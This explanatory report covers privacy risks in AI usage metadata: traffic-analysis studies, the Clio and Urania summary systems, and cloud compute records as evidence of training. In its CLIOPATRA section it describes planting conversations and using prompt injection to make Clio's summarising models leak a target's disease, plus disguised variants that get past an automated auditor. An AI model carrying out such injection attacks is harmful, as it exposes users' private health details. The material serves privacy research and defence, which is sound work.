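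*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the remaining metadata reveals. The researchers sent 60 prompts to each of 10 open models 100 times, for a total of 60,000 interactions. The prompts covered six categories: summarising, writing code, mathematics, logic, technical explanation and adversarial requests. The researchers tested whether a classifier (a program that sorts examples into known groups) could identify the model that answered, or the category of a prompt that was not in its training data. In a separate test, they checked whether it could identify which of 10 kinds of task, such as clinical reasoning or contract analysis, a team of two to five AI agents was working on.

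| What the classifier had to name | Random guessing | Headline result | Result in the detailed analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10% | 97.7% | 95.7% |
| Prompt category | 16.7% | 76.7% | 67.4%, from response traffic only |
| Agents' task | 10% | Up to 90.7% | 85.3% to 86.0% |

The figures for models and tasks are balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for each group, so a classifier can't score well by always naming the most common group. The paper doesn't explain why its headline figures are higher, and it gives two different counts of the agent runs, 2,838 and 3,970. The lower results are still far above chance, and they are safer to rely on because the paper shows the method behind them.

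The conditions favoured the observer because the classifier chose among groups it had been trained on, each prompt category contained only 10 prompts, and the observer knew where every interaction began and ended. Accuracy on the task fell from 83 to 52 per cent when the researchers trained the classifier on agents that communicated directly and tested it on agents that worked through a central planner, or the reverse. Increasing the number of candidate models from 5 to 20 lowered accuracy less, from 98.5 to 92.2 per cent.

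The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common adversarial prompts are. Adversarial prompts made up a sixth of the test, and about 66 per cent of the prompts that the classifier labelled adversarial really were. It wrongly flagged about 7 per cent of the other prompts. If only one prompt in 1,000 were adversarial, the same error rates would produce about 710 correct flags and 72,000 false ones per million prompts. An employer who used such a classifier to look for misuse would spend nearly all their time investigating ordinary requests.

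Pouryousef and colleagues tested two simple defences against attempts to identify the model. Wrapping the user's prompt in extra instructions cut the accuracy of identification from 93.2 to 69.5 per cent. Varying the randomness of the model's answers cut it to between 75.0 and 88.8 per cent.

### Sensitive topics and whole conversations

Someone looking for dissidents or patients would want to pick out one sensitive topic from ordinary traffic. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested this with questions about whether money laundering is legal. They put 100 versions of the question to 28 commercially available models, 100 times each, and mixed them with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. For 17 of the models, they project that an observer could find 5 to 20 per cent of the money-laundering conversations with no false alarms, even if there were 10,000 ordinary conversations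 for each one on the topic.

The test set is too small to confirm this projection. Even if a classifier had raised no false alarms on the 11,716 unrelated questions, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as one in 4,000. With 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the topic, that rate would produce two or three false alarms for each real conversation on the topic. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading, but note that their classifiers improved with more training data and that a real observer might watch the same person many times. They tested only one topic, so the results may not hold for others, such as cancer or a political party.

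They then tried three defences on GPT-4o mini, a model that remained vulnerable when others improved. Their score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of target conversations found, and 100 per cent is perfect.

| Defence | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding text of random length to each piece of the answer | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
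| Mixing in fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Sending tokens in batches worked much better on most of the other models tested. Fake packets kept the answers quick but typically doubled or tripled the traffic. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or never replied. All the attack results predate those fixes. McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, think the random text Microsoft adds probably removes the practical risk from current attack techniques, though later ones could change that.

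Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NETECHO*, tried to reconstruct the conversations themselves. They report that their system, NetEcho, recovered about 70 per cent of the information in medical and legal conversations and succeeded in 95 per cent of cases, but a reconstruction needed to be only 50 per cent similar to the original to count as a success. The medical prompts were also so formulaic that the stock examples NetEcho started from already scored 85 per cent for shared wording. The full reconstruction raised this to 88 per cent at best. The legal answers are stronger evidence because their character-by-character similarity rose from about 42 per cent to between 49 and 94 per cent, depending on how the chatbot was set up.

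Only one of the seven common set-ups examined had full defences. In simulations, adding up to 20 per cent fake packets usually made little difference to how well an observer could identify the topic. Doubling the number of packets reduced accuracy to between 12 and 39 per cent. A provider that adds only a few fake packets may therefore increase its traffic and gain almost no protection.

### Habits over many sessions

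A few months of sessions can reveal a lot about a person, even if each session reveals little. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) built a system called AgentPrint. It first uses encrypted traffic to identify which specialised AI agent a person is using, such as one for literature searches or one for diagnosing diseases. It then guesses the person's occupation from the agents they use over time.

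AgentPrint identified the right agent out of 50 with 86.7 per cent accuracy. It also made three guesses at each simulated user's occupational group, choosing from 12 broad groups. One of the three was right for 73.9 per cent of users in occupations where language models are most useful, and for 58.9 per cent across all 923 occupations in a US government-sponsored database. Three random guesses would succeed about a quarter of the time if the groups were equally large.

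The simulated results may overstate how well AgentPrint infers occupations, because the simulated users' behaviour came from descriptions of each occupation's tasks, and AgentPrint uses such descriptions to link agents with occupations. The test on real people avoids this circularity. The figure there was 69.1 per cent, but the test had only 49 participants. Such a record could also reveal more sensitive things than occupation. Zhang, Deng and colleagues suggest that repeated use of a diagnostic agent could point to an illness, though they didn't test that.

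### What an overseer sees instead

An eavesdropper and the recipient of a log see different things, so results about one don't transfer directly to the other.

| | Eavesdropper on the network | Recipient of a detailed log | Recipient of daily totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes and times | Each packet | Each request and tool call | Sums for the day |
| Model and tools | Has to guess | Often named | Perhaps a count for each |
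| Person | Perhaps the connection they use | Usually an account or a code | None, if the group is large |

The recipient of a detailed log is in some ways better placed than an eavesdropper. AgentPrint's second stage needs only a list of the agents a person used. An eavesdropper has to reconstruct that list from packets, with errors, but a log may already contain it. The accuracy of the occupation guesses rose almost in step with that of the first stage, so exact names would probably improve them further. Padding and fake packets don't help here, because they disguise traffic on its way to the user and the recipient never looks at that traffic. The contributor has to remove the agents' names or replace them with broader categories, such as "medical" instead of "diagnosis of skin conditions".

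The sizes recorded in a log can also reveal what kind of request someone made. In the test by Pouryousef and colleagues, the traffic that carried the prompts was enough to identify the category 51.7 per cent of the time. Length was a strong clue, because the median summarising prompt included the text to summarise and took up 1,388 bytes, while the medians for the other categories ranged from 78 to 283. The hospital's log records the length of every prompt, so its recipient would have the same clue without watching any traffic. Recording lengths in broad bands would weaken the clue, but most requests in a band for very long prompts would still include a document.

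For the answers, most of the signal came from packet timing and sizes, which ordinary logs leave out. The classifier reached 55.4 per cent accuracy from timing alone and 49.1 per cent from sizes alone. Accuracy fell by 8.3 percentage points when the researchers removed packet sizes from the full set of measurements, by 7.3 points when they removed timing, and by less than a tenth of a point when they removed the total volume of the answer.

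The classifier did just as well without volume because packet sizes and timing already contained the same information. With volume alone, it still named the right category 37.1 per cent of the time, more than twice the rate of random guessing. The closest equivalent to volume in a log is the number of tokens in each answer.

None of these studies tested daily totals. The hospital's total for 640 tasks combines long and short answers from many staff, so it should reveal very little about any single request. That protection disappears when the group is small. If the legal office has one lawyer, its daily total is a record of that lawyer's work, and a total of zero means they were probably away.

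The order of events deserves as much care as their size. Pouryousef and colleagues identified the agents' task 54.0 to 58.7 per cent of the time from the timing and structure of the work, without information about sizes or volumes. A log that lists an agent's tool calls in order with millisecond timestamps shows less detail about the traffic but usually includes the tools' names. The hospital's report on quick approvals doesn't need to include the order of events.

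Records that cover a shorter period limit both linkage and inference. Discussing the US government's collection of call records, Patrick Mutchler, who co-wrote the phone study, said in Stanford News (2016) that a shorter time window could reduce the number of people caught in a search. A shorter AI log also contains fewer occasions that a colleague could recognise and fewer tools from which to guess a person's occupation.

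Replacing each user's code every week is meant to have this effect even when the recipient keeps the log for longer, but it may not work if people's habits are distinctive. *Temporal and cultural limits of privacy in smartphone app usage* treats the list of apps a person uses in a month as a kind of fingerprint. In data on 3.5 million people in 33 countries, these lists changed slowly from month to month. If a manager's mix of AI tools is as stable, a recipient could match this week's code with last week's and link the weeks into one long record. The hospital can prevent this by reporting tool use for all managers together.

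## Summaries of how people use AI systems

Counts, times and tool names show how much people use an AI system, but little about what they use it for. Finding that out requires reading the conversations, which a provider can have a language model do. People then see only a usage summary, which describes what groups of users do and contains no conversations. At the hospital, one line of such a summary might be "Staff draft letters to employees returning from sick leave".

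A label that summarizes how people use an AI system comes from private text, so its safety depends on how the provider produces it. Anthropic relies on instructions to models and on minimum group sizes. Google has built systems that also add random noise, which gives a mathematical privacy guarantee but makes the summaries vaguer.

### How Clio works

Anthropic's system, Clio, summarises conversations with the company's model, Claude. Anthropic renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it processes a random sample of conversations:

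- Extract attributes. A small model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done, or how harmful the conversation seems on a scale of 1 to 5. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details. Ordinary software works out simpler attributes, such as the number of turns.
- Group similar conversations. A second model converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts the answers into groups around central points.
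- Enforce minimum sizes. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
- Describe each group. A larger model reads 50 of the group's short answers, along with 50 similar ones from outside it, and writes a title and a two-sentence description. Its instructions also tell it to leave out private details.
- Audit the descriptions. A model rates each one for privacy, and Clio removes those that fail.

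Clio then arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and work down to something much narrower.

If the hospital manager's conversation were in the sample, the first model might write that the user wanted to offer part-time work to an employee on sick leave. Clio would put this with similar requests from other workplaces. An analyst would see a title such as "Draft workplace letters about absence" and the number of conversations in the group. (Anthropic's published results leave out business customers, so a real hospital's account wouldn't appear in them.)

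To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94 per cent of them to the right broad category, and 84 per cent of a similar set about harmful topics. Tamkin and colleagues also estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations would cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

### What outsiders have learned from it

Anthropic's announcement, *Clio* (2024), gives results from a million conversations. Web and mobile app development made up more than 10 per cent of them, education more than 7 per cent, and business strategy and operations nearly 6 per cent.

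In 2026 Anthropic let outside researchers choose questions to study about how people use Claude. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes studies by groups at Stanford and Oxford and by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers received descriptions of groups of conversations, along with counts, but never the conversations themselves. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations it studied, people gave Claude tasks that affect others or are hard to undo.

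Researchers who can't read the conversations can't easily tell when a summary is wrong. The three groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, where they could check the answers against the text. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes several limits of using Claude to summarise conversations. If a question asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. Claude also tends to exaggerate in its descriptions, so ordinary legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data produce different groups. The accuracy figures from 2024 apply only to topics, not to judgements about Claude's behaviour or users' feelings.

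Anthropic therefore advises against using these groups to measure how common a harm is, and recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories instead. A regulator who read "uncritical sycophancy, 4 per cent of conversations" as a measurement would be relying on a number the method can't support.

### Clio's own privacy tests

Tamkin and colleagues tested the privacy steps on 5,000 conversations. A model scored the text at each stage from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant the text could identify an individual or a small group, 3 meant it narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand people, and 5 meant it contained no identifying details. About 10 per cent of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5 per cent of the first model's summaries. None of the final group descriptions scored 3 or below.

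Tamkin and colleagues tested the scoring model on 1,237 group descriptions after adding invented private details to about half of them. The model classified 98 per cent correctly.

In this design, an auditing model both protects the summaries and measures how well they are protected, so any kind of leak it can't recognise gets past both the safeguard and the test. The scale also rates how easily a summary could identify someone, not how much it could harm them. "A man in his forties with lung cancer asks about breathing trouble" wouldn't identify the man to a stranger, but it might to a colleague who already knew about his breathing trouble.

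Anthropic later commissioned a team at Imperial College London to try to identify someone from the group descriptions in the three outside studies. The team had two weeks and $1,000 of credit for using Claude. It identified nobody, but it linked one group to a popular open-source project because the description contained distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy breach, but it plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially in future studies.

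Readers can sometimes recover a withheld small count by subtraction, as with the hospital's legal office. Anthropic doesn't treat this as harmful in itself, since the reader still has no name to attach to the conversations.

### CLIOPATRA

The Imperial team worked only from finished summaries. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tests a more active attacker, who holds conversations with the AI system in the hope that Clio will analyse them together with a target's. A minimum group size protects someone only if the other members of the group are unrelated to each other. If the attacker supplies the other 49 conversations in a group of 50, the group contains only one real user. The attacker also uses the added conversations to manipulate the models that write the summaries, an attack known as prompt injection.

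Annamalai and colleagues ran their own version of Clio on 1,000 WildChat conversations and added artificial medical conversations as targets. They attacked 100 targets, one at a time. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to find out which disease the conversation mentioned. In the results below, the attacker answered only when a summary seemed to reveal the disease.

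| Models used to run Clio | Targets for which the attacker named a disease | Correct answers | Correct when guessing without Clio, same targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65 of 100 | 98.4% | 20.0% |
| LLaMA | 20 of 100 | 100% | 20.0% |
| Gemma | 19 of 100 | 100% | 15.8% |
| Claude | 17 of 100 | 100% | 23.5% |

The paper's main result, that the attack recovered 65 per cent of medical histories with nearly 100 per cent precision, comes from the Qwen models. The attack worked on 17 per cent of targets with Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions. Seventeen correct answers out of 17 is also a small sample, so the true precision could plausibly be as low as 84 per cent, though that would still be far better than guessing.

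The attack got much harder as the dataset grew. With 100,000 conversations and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it worked on 2 per cent of targets when Claude models ran Clio. A guess from the same facts, without the summaries, would have been correct about half the time, so the attack mainly made the attacker certain about a couple of people rather than revealing new information about many.

The problem starts with the first summary. Claude Haiku 3, the small model Anthropic originally used for this step, left the disease in 49 per cent of its summaries of the target conversations. Tamkin and colleagues' figure of 1.5 per cent is much lower partly because most conversations contain nothing medical, and partly because a summary that mentions a disease without linking it to a name or a small community would pass on their scale. Haiku 3 dates from 2024, and newer models may follow the instruction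 better. Anthropic has said it plans to keep upgrading the models in Clio.

In a test with five known symptoms, the attacker extracted a disease from 163 group descriptions across the four model families. The automated auditor flagged none of them and gave over half of them the top score for privacy. Its explanations were that the descriptions contained no names or locations and that the symptoms were generic. Replacing the auditor with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, didn't help. Tamkin and colleagues had measured 98 per cent accuracy on kinds of leak they had inserted themselves, but that figure poorly predicted how well the audit would detect this kind.

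### How realistic the attack is

Annamalai and colleagues assume, in the attacker's favour, that the attacker can see the summaries, knows some facts about the target, and has access to the same models as the provider. The analysed sample must also include the target's conversation and enough of the attacker's conversations. The experiments used artificial targets and did not involve a live system.

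Anthropic's threat model from August 2026, in the appendix to its outside studies, covers attackers who plant conversations. Anthropic thinks such an attack is possible but would take effort "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to act or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would have to survive random sampling from a very large volume of traffic, form a group above the minimum size, and get past automated and human review.

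Sampling is the strongest of these defences. If a study takes one conversation in 1,000, a particular target is absent 99.9 per cent of the time, whatever the attacker does. Automated review is the weakest, given how the auditor performed. Human review is better, but it may miss a version of the attack that Annamalai and colleagues designed to produce harmless-looking descriptions. With Claude models and five known symptoms, this version succeeded on 25 per cent of targets, against 26 per cent for the undisguised one. Only about 15 per cent of the disguised descriptions mentioned an age, gender or symptom that might alert a reviewer.

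In *Research highlight*, a post on his blog *Ted is writing things*, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines calls for the standards that apply in cryptography, where nobody takes a new protocol seriously unless it is clear which attackers it resists. He concedes that Clio may not need differential privacy in practice, because Anthropic samples the data and wasn't sharing the results publicly. But he objects that the 2024 paper presented Clio's design as safe even without those two conditions. The August 2026 threat model largely meets this objection. However, Anthropic published the group descriptions from all three outside studies that same month, so the second condition no longer holds.

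### Urania

Google's *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) aims to produce similar summaries with a privacy guarantee that doesn't depend on a model following instructions. It uses differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can change the published result.

Urania begins much as Clio does, with a model that summarises each conversation and another that converts the summary into numbers. It then finds the central points of the groups with a version of k-means that adds noise. Without noise, one very unusual conversation could pull a central point towards itself and so reveal its presence in the data. Urania assigns each conversation to the group with the nearest central point. It also adds noise to the size of each group and skips any group whose noisy size is below a threshold.

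For each remaining group, a model reads a sample of conversations and chooses up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts how often each keyword occurs, adds noise to the counts and keeps the keywords with the highest results. A model then writes a description of the group from these keywords alone. The keyword list must not reveal private information either. Google can draw it from public data, or from the private conversations by adding noise and keeping only words that enough conversations share.

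The noise in the keyword counts determines how common something must be before it shows. One conversation can change up to five counts, so the average size of the noise on each count is about five divided by the ε for this step. (A smaller ε means stronger privacy.) At ε = 1 the average is about 5. With 200 keywords, the luckiest of them will typically gain about 23 from noise alone, because

200 × ½ × e^(−23/5) ≈ 1

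A real keyword must therefore occur in well over 20 of the sampled conversations to stand out reliably. Keywords for a patient's rare disease or a rare kind of misuse won't occur that often.

The total ε is the sum of the ε values of the separate stages, which in the table include 1 for estimating group sizes and 1 for building the keyword list. Topic coverage is the share of topics found by a simplified copy of Clio that also appear in Urania's summaries.

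| Setting | Clustering ε | Keyword-count ε | Total ε | Topic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | – | No guarantee | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |

A total of 17 allows one conversation to make some result about 24 million times as likely, which is hardly a limit. A total of 5 allows a factor of about 150. *How to DP-fy Your Data* gives a rule of thumb that values below ten are reasonable. Only the last two settings meet it, and they lose about three-quarters or more of the topics. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the noisy clustering, which produced about 3,700 groups at the weakest setting and only 300 at the strongest. A better clustering method might recover some of the loss.

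Language models that compared the two systems' summaries preferred Urania's 62 to 70 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence of quality, because both systems averaged below 1.4 when a model scored the summaries separately on a scale of 1 to 5. The examples Liu and colleagues give favour the Clio-like system. In one, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The Clio-like system filed this under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues acknowledge that human judges might notice the lost detail more than models do.

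### How well Urania protects conversations

*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) tests whether an attacker can tell that one sensitive conversation was among 100. The score is the chance that the attacker ranks a run with the conversation above a run without it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The attacker scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the Clio-like system. Knop and Liu say Urania's protection is significantly stronger, but the test had only 200 runs, half of them with the conversation. Chance alone would typically move each score by about 0.04, so the difference could easily be luck.

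CLIOPATRA, by Annamalai and colleagues, is a tougher test that attacks a worst-case version of Urania whose keyword list consists of diseases. At ε = 25, between 15 and 51 per cent of the attacker's answers were correct, depending on the models, compared with 100 per cent against Clio in the same test. The noise sometimes put an unrelated disease into a description, so the attacker could no longer trust the description. At ε = 50, the share of correct answers rose to between 58 and 100 per cent.

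Knop and Liu write that the guarantee makes it "impossible" for the model to reveal sensitive data, even under prompt injection. The result at ε = 50 shows that this claim is too strong. The model that writes the description never sees a conversation, but a sensitive keyword can reach it if there is too little noise. Still, even at ε = 25, where the formal guarantee is almost meaningless, noise protected sensitive data better than the automated auditor did in Clio. Peter Kairouz of Google co-wrote both the Urania and the CLIOPATRA papers, so a test by people with no stake in either system would be useful.

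Urania's privacy guarantee applies to each conversation rather than to each person. For someone who discusses an illness in ten conversations, the guarantee is ten times weaker, so a total ε of 5 becomes 50. Liu and colleagues leave protecting all of a user's conversations together to future work.

Google has since used Urania on real conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies it to requests to create and edit images with Nano Banana, Google's image model. These requests often involve pictures of users or their families, so Google restricts access to them especially tightly. Urania suits this study because the aim was to find broad trends, so losing small topics was acceptable.

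Overseers often want to combine attributes, which is harder. *SHIP* (2026), which proposes a newer method with the same kind of guarantee, notes that earlier work mostly published separate noisy counts for each attribute. Such counts might show how many conversations were about medicine and how many were in Portuguese, but not how many were both.

### Provably private insights

Urania limits what readers can learn from the summaries, but the company that runs it still holds the conversations. Users have to trust that employees don't read them and that the company runs the software it has described.

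Google's later design addresses this by running the analysis in trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can prove which program they run and hide the data from the machine's owner. Google Research announced the system in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying technology, which Google built to analyse data from large numbers of devices.

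Inside the protected environment, a language model that Google calls a "Data Expert" reads the data and answers questions about it, such as which topic a conversation belongs to. A program then adds up the answers under differential privacy, and only the noisy results leave the environment. The model's mistakes don't weaken the privacy guarantee, because it comes from the noise that the program adds afterwards. *Toward Provably Private Insights into AI Use* (Tandon, 2026) says that Google has published the system's design as open source. According to the slides for her talk, hosted by USENIX, outsiders can rebuild the privacy-critical programs from the published code and check that the result matches the program that the processor reports running.

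Users still have to trust the processor. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a further design that adds cryptography to reduce how much users must trust any single party. Proving that the right program ran also doesn't show that its answers are right. If the Data Expert model confuses questions about chemistry homework with questions about explosives, the totals will be wrong, and nobody can open a few conversations to find out. Anthropic's outside researchers had the same difficulty, but authorised Anthropic staff can look at individual conversations for limited purposes. Google's stated goal is that no human ever sees the data before it is aggregated.

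### Finding rare misuse

Clio, Urania and provably private insights protect different things from different people. Anthropic also runs Clio in a second version, for enforcing its rules.

| | What limits disclosure | Whom it restricts | What it protects | One serious case of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clio for research | Model instructions, minimum sizes, audits; no formal guarantee | Analysts and outside readers, but less reliably those who plant conversations | Groups above a minimum number of conversations and accounts | Dropped |
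| Clio for safety | Access controls | Everyone except a few authorised staff | Nothing, from those staff | Can appear, with a link to the account |
| Urania | Differential privacy | Anyone who sees the summaries | One conversation | Hidden by noise |
| Provably private insights | Differential privacy and protected hardware | Readers and the company's own staff | Whatever unit the noise is set to hide | Hidden by noise, and no one can open the record |

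Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change a report, so it hides rare misuse just as it hides an individual patient. Suppose a report is meant to raise an alarm if even one conversation contains a plan for a serious attack, and it misses 10 per cent of such cases. At ε = 1, the report can be at most 2.72 times as likely to stay silent without that conversation as with it, so it stays silent at most 27 per cent of the time when nobody has planned an attack. It would then raise a false alarm at least 73 per cent of the time, which is too often to be useful.

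At ε = 5 the definition permits a false-alarm rate as low as 0.6 per cent, so a weak guarantee could reveal a single dangerous conversation. It could just as easily reveal a single patient's illness, because the noise doesn't depend on whether a conversation is dangerous or merely private.

Minimum group sizes also hide small patterns. Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. They also keep the number of groups secret, because publishing it would help people work out how much coordinated misuse could go unnoticed. Anthropic plans larger minimums, which will protect users better but hide more from outside researchers. Random sampling misses most single cases before these steps begin.

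Summaries can reveal more about large-scale misuse than individual conversations do. In 2024, Clio found a large group of conversations, spread across many accounts, that asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts belonged to a network producing spam, and Anthropic removed them. Clio also exposed errors in the classifiers Anthropic uses to catch harmful conversations. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, for example, and wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs.

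The safety version of Clio can do this work because it omits most of the privacy steps. It has no minimum group sizes and no privacy audit, and authorised staff can trace its results to individual accounts. A few members of Anthropic's safety team review suspicious groups and read conversations where necessary. Anthropic doesn't punish users automatically based on the results. Anthropic has not found one kind of summary that both hides individuals and reveals rare misuse, so it produces two kinds and restricts access to the one that reveals misuse.

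Outside researchers get summaries of groups of conversations, with some parts missing. Anthropic shared most of the groups that described misuse in the three studies, but altered or removed those that described how users had got around its safeguards. In each study, the changes affected between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the groups and between 3.0 and 4.3 per cent of the conversations. The decision is reasonable because publishing those methods would help others copy them, but a regulator checking whether the safeguards work would want to see those groups. The regulator depends on Anthropic's staff to find and pass on that evidence, as well as evidence of single dangerous cases.

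## Computing records as evidence of AI training

A regulator that relies on usage summaries depends on the AI company for evidence. Computing records are a partly independent source because many AI companies rent their chips from cloud providers, which keep their own billing records. These records can also help show whether a customer is training a very large AI model, which brings extra legal duties in some places. Training creates or improves a model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The other main use of AI chips is inference, running a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks.

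In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that cloud providers act as intermediaries between AI companies and governments, as banks do to combat money laundering. A bank checks who its customers are, keeps records, investigates suspicious transactions and can block an account. A cloud provider would do the equivalent for the few customers who rent enough chips to train the most advanced models, and would also help protect those models from theft. It could keep the detailed records to itself and contact a regulator only when the law required it, for example when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

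When Heim and colleagues wrote, a US executive order was about to require providers to report foreign customers' largest training runs. The government revoked that order in January 2025 (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Ansari also finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

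### Five levels of data

Suppose a company rents 20,000 AI chips for 90 days and tells the provider it will use them to run a chatbot. Heim and colleagues sort the data that could test this claim into five levels. The last column applies these levels to the example.

| Level | Examples | What the provider could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, payment card, internet addresses | Who is renting the chips, if the details are genuine |
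| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done |
| Cluster (a group of linked computers) | Power use, traffic between computers | Whether the chips are working together on one job |
| Node (a single computer) | How busy its chips and memory are | Whether the activity resembles training or inference |
| Workload content | Code, data, training settings | Which model the customer is running or training, and on what data |

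According to Heim and colleagues, who interviewed six providers and read published privacy policies, providers already collect the first three levels, and some collect the fourth. Providers normally can't keep or inspect the fifth level, raw operational data, because they design their services to keep customers' code and data private. The other four levels are metadata, although the first names people directly.

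Heim and colleagues suggest starting with the hardware, because even customers who give a false name can hardly change the provider's own record of how many chips they used and for how long. The provider would list the chip configurations large enough to train a frontier model, check the identity of anyone who wants one, and ask what they intend to do with it. Software would then compare the customer's answer with the cluster and node data, and staff would follow up when the result is uncertain.

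This arrangement is weakest when the AI company owns the data centre or has close financial ties to the provider, since both may gain from a false report. For such cases, Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections.

### Estimating computing from a bill

A bill gives the number of chips and the hours of use. To estimate how much computing they did, the provider also needs each chip's top speed and its utilisation, which is the share of that speed the chip actually achieves:

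operations = chips × peak operations per second × seconds × utilisation

An operation is a single addition or multiplication. The H100, a widely used AI chip made by NVIDIA, can perform 989 trillion of them a second with 16-bit numbers, according to Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*. That is roughly 10^15. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds. At 40 per cent utilisation, the 20,000 chips would perform

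20,000 × 10^15 × 7,776,000 × 0.40 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25

The bill doesn't show utilisation. If it was between 30 and 50 per cent, the total is between 4.7 × 10^25 and 7.8 × 10^25.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10^26. If the customer used the whole rental to train one model, the training would be well above the EU threshold and somewhat below California's.

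The first conclusion is much more certain than the second. The run would pass 10^25 at only 6.4 per cent utilisation. It would reach 10^26 at 64 per cent, which is above the assumed range but not impossible.

The number of operations a bill represents also depends on the number format. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the peak speed of NVIDIA's older A100 chip doubles, from 312 to 624 trillion operations a second, when it switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. If the rented chips' speed also doubled, the same bill at 40 per cent utilisation would correspond to about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, above California's threshold.

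A bill gives only an upper limit on the computing used to train any one model, because it doesn't show how the customer divided the total. The chips may have trained one model or ten smaller ones, or they may have run a chatbot. Billing data are therefore better for ruling customers out. Someone who rents 500 of these chips for 90 days can't perform more than 3.9 × 10^24 operations, or 7.8 × 10^24 at double speed, so that rental alone can't produce a model above the EU threshold. The provider can rule this customer out without examining more detailed data. But it knows only its own bills, so checking a run spread over several providers would require adding up their figures.

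Providers also have to set the filter at the right number of chips. Heim and colleagues write that a run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. But if each chip has a peak rate of 10^15 operations a second, 60,000 would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in that time, and roughly 38,000 would be enough to reach 10^26. A provider that looked only at customers with at least 60,000 chips could miss a run that California's law covers.

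A power meter can give a rough estimate of how much work the chips did, since every operation uses energy. But Kimpson and colleagues found in tests on A100s that the energy needed for one operation varies widely with the number format and the data. In the worst case, the power record couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of what the machine could do in the same time in its declared format. This figure fell to 5.9 per cent under the tightest conditions they considered, which include letting the verifier rerun the declared work. But rerunning it requires the customer's code and data, which the use of metadata was supposed to keep private.

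### Telling training from inference

Workload classification means inferring from records like these whether computers are training a model, running one (inference) or doing something else. It is possible because training and inference load the hardware differently. In a large training run, the chips calculate together at high power, then draw less while they exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) puts this cycle at about a second. Power use during inference is less regular because the mix of requests keeps changing.

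Training also takes about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). This is because the chip has to calculate how to adjust the parameters as well as produce an output.

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a chip's own sensors can distinguish AI training from other uses. They recorded nine readings once a second: how busy the processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the rates at which data entered and left the chip. They made 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA chip, of which 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

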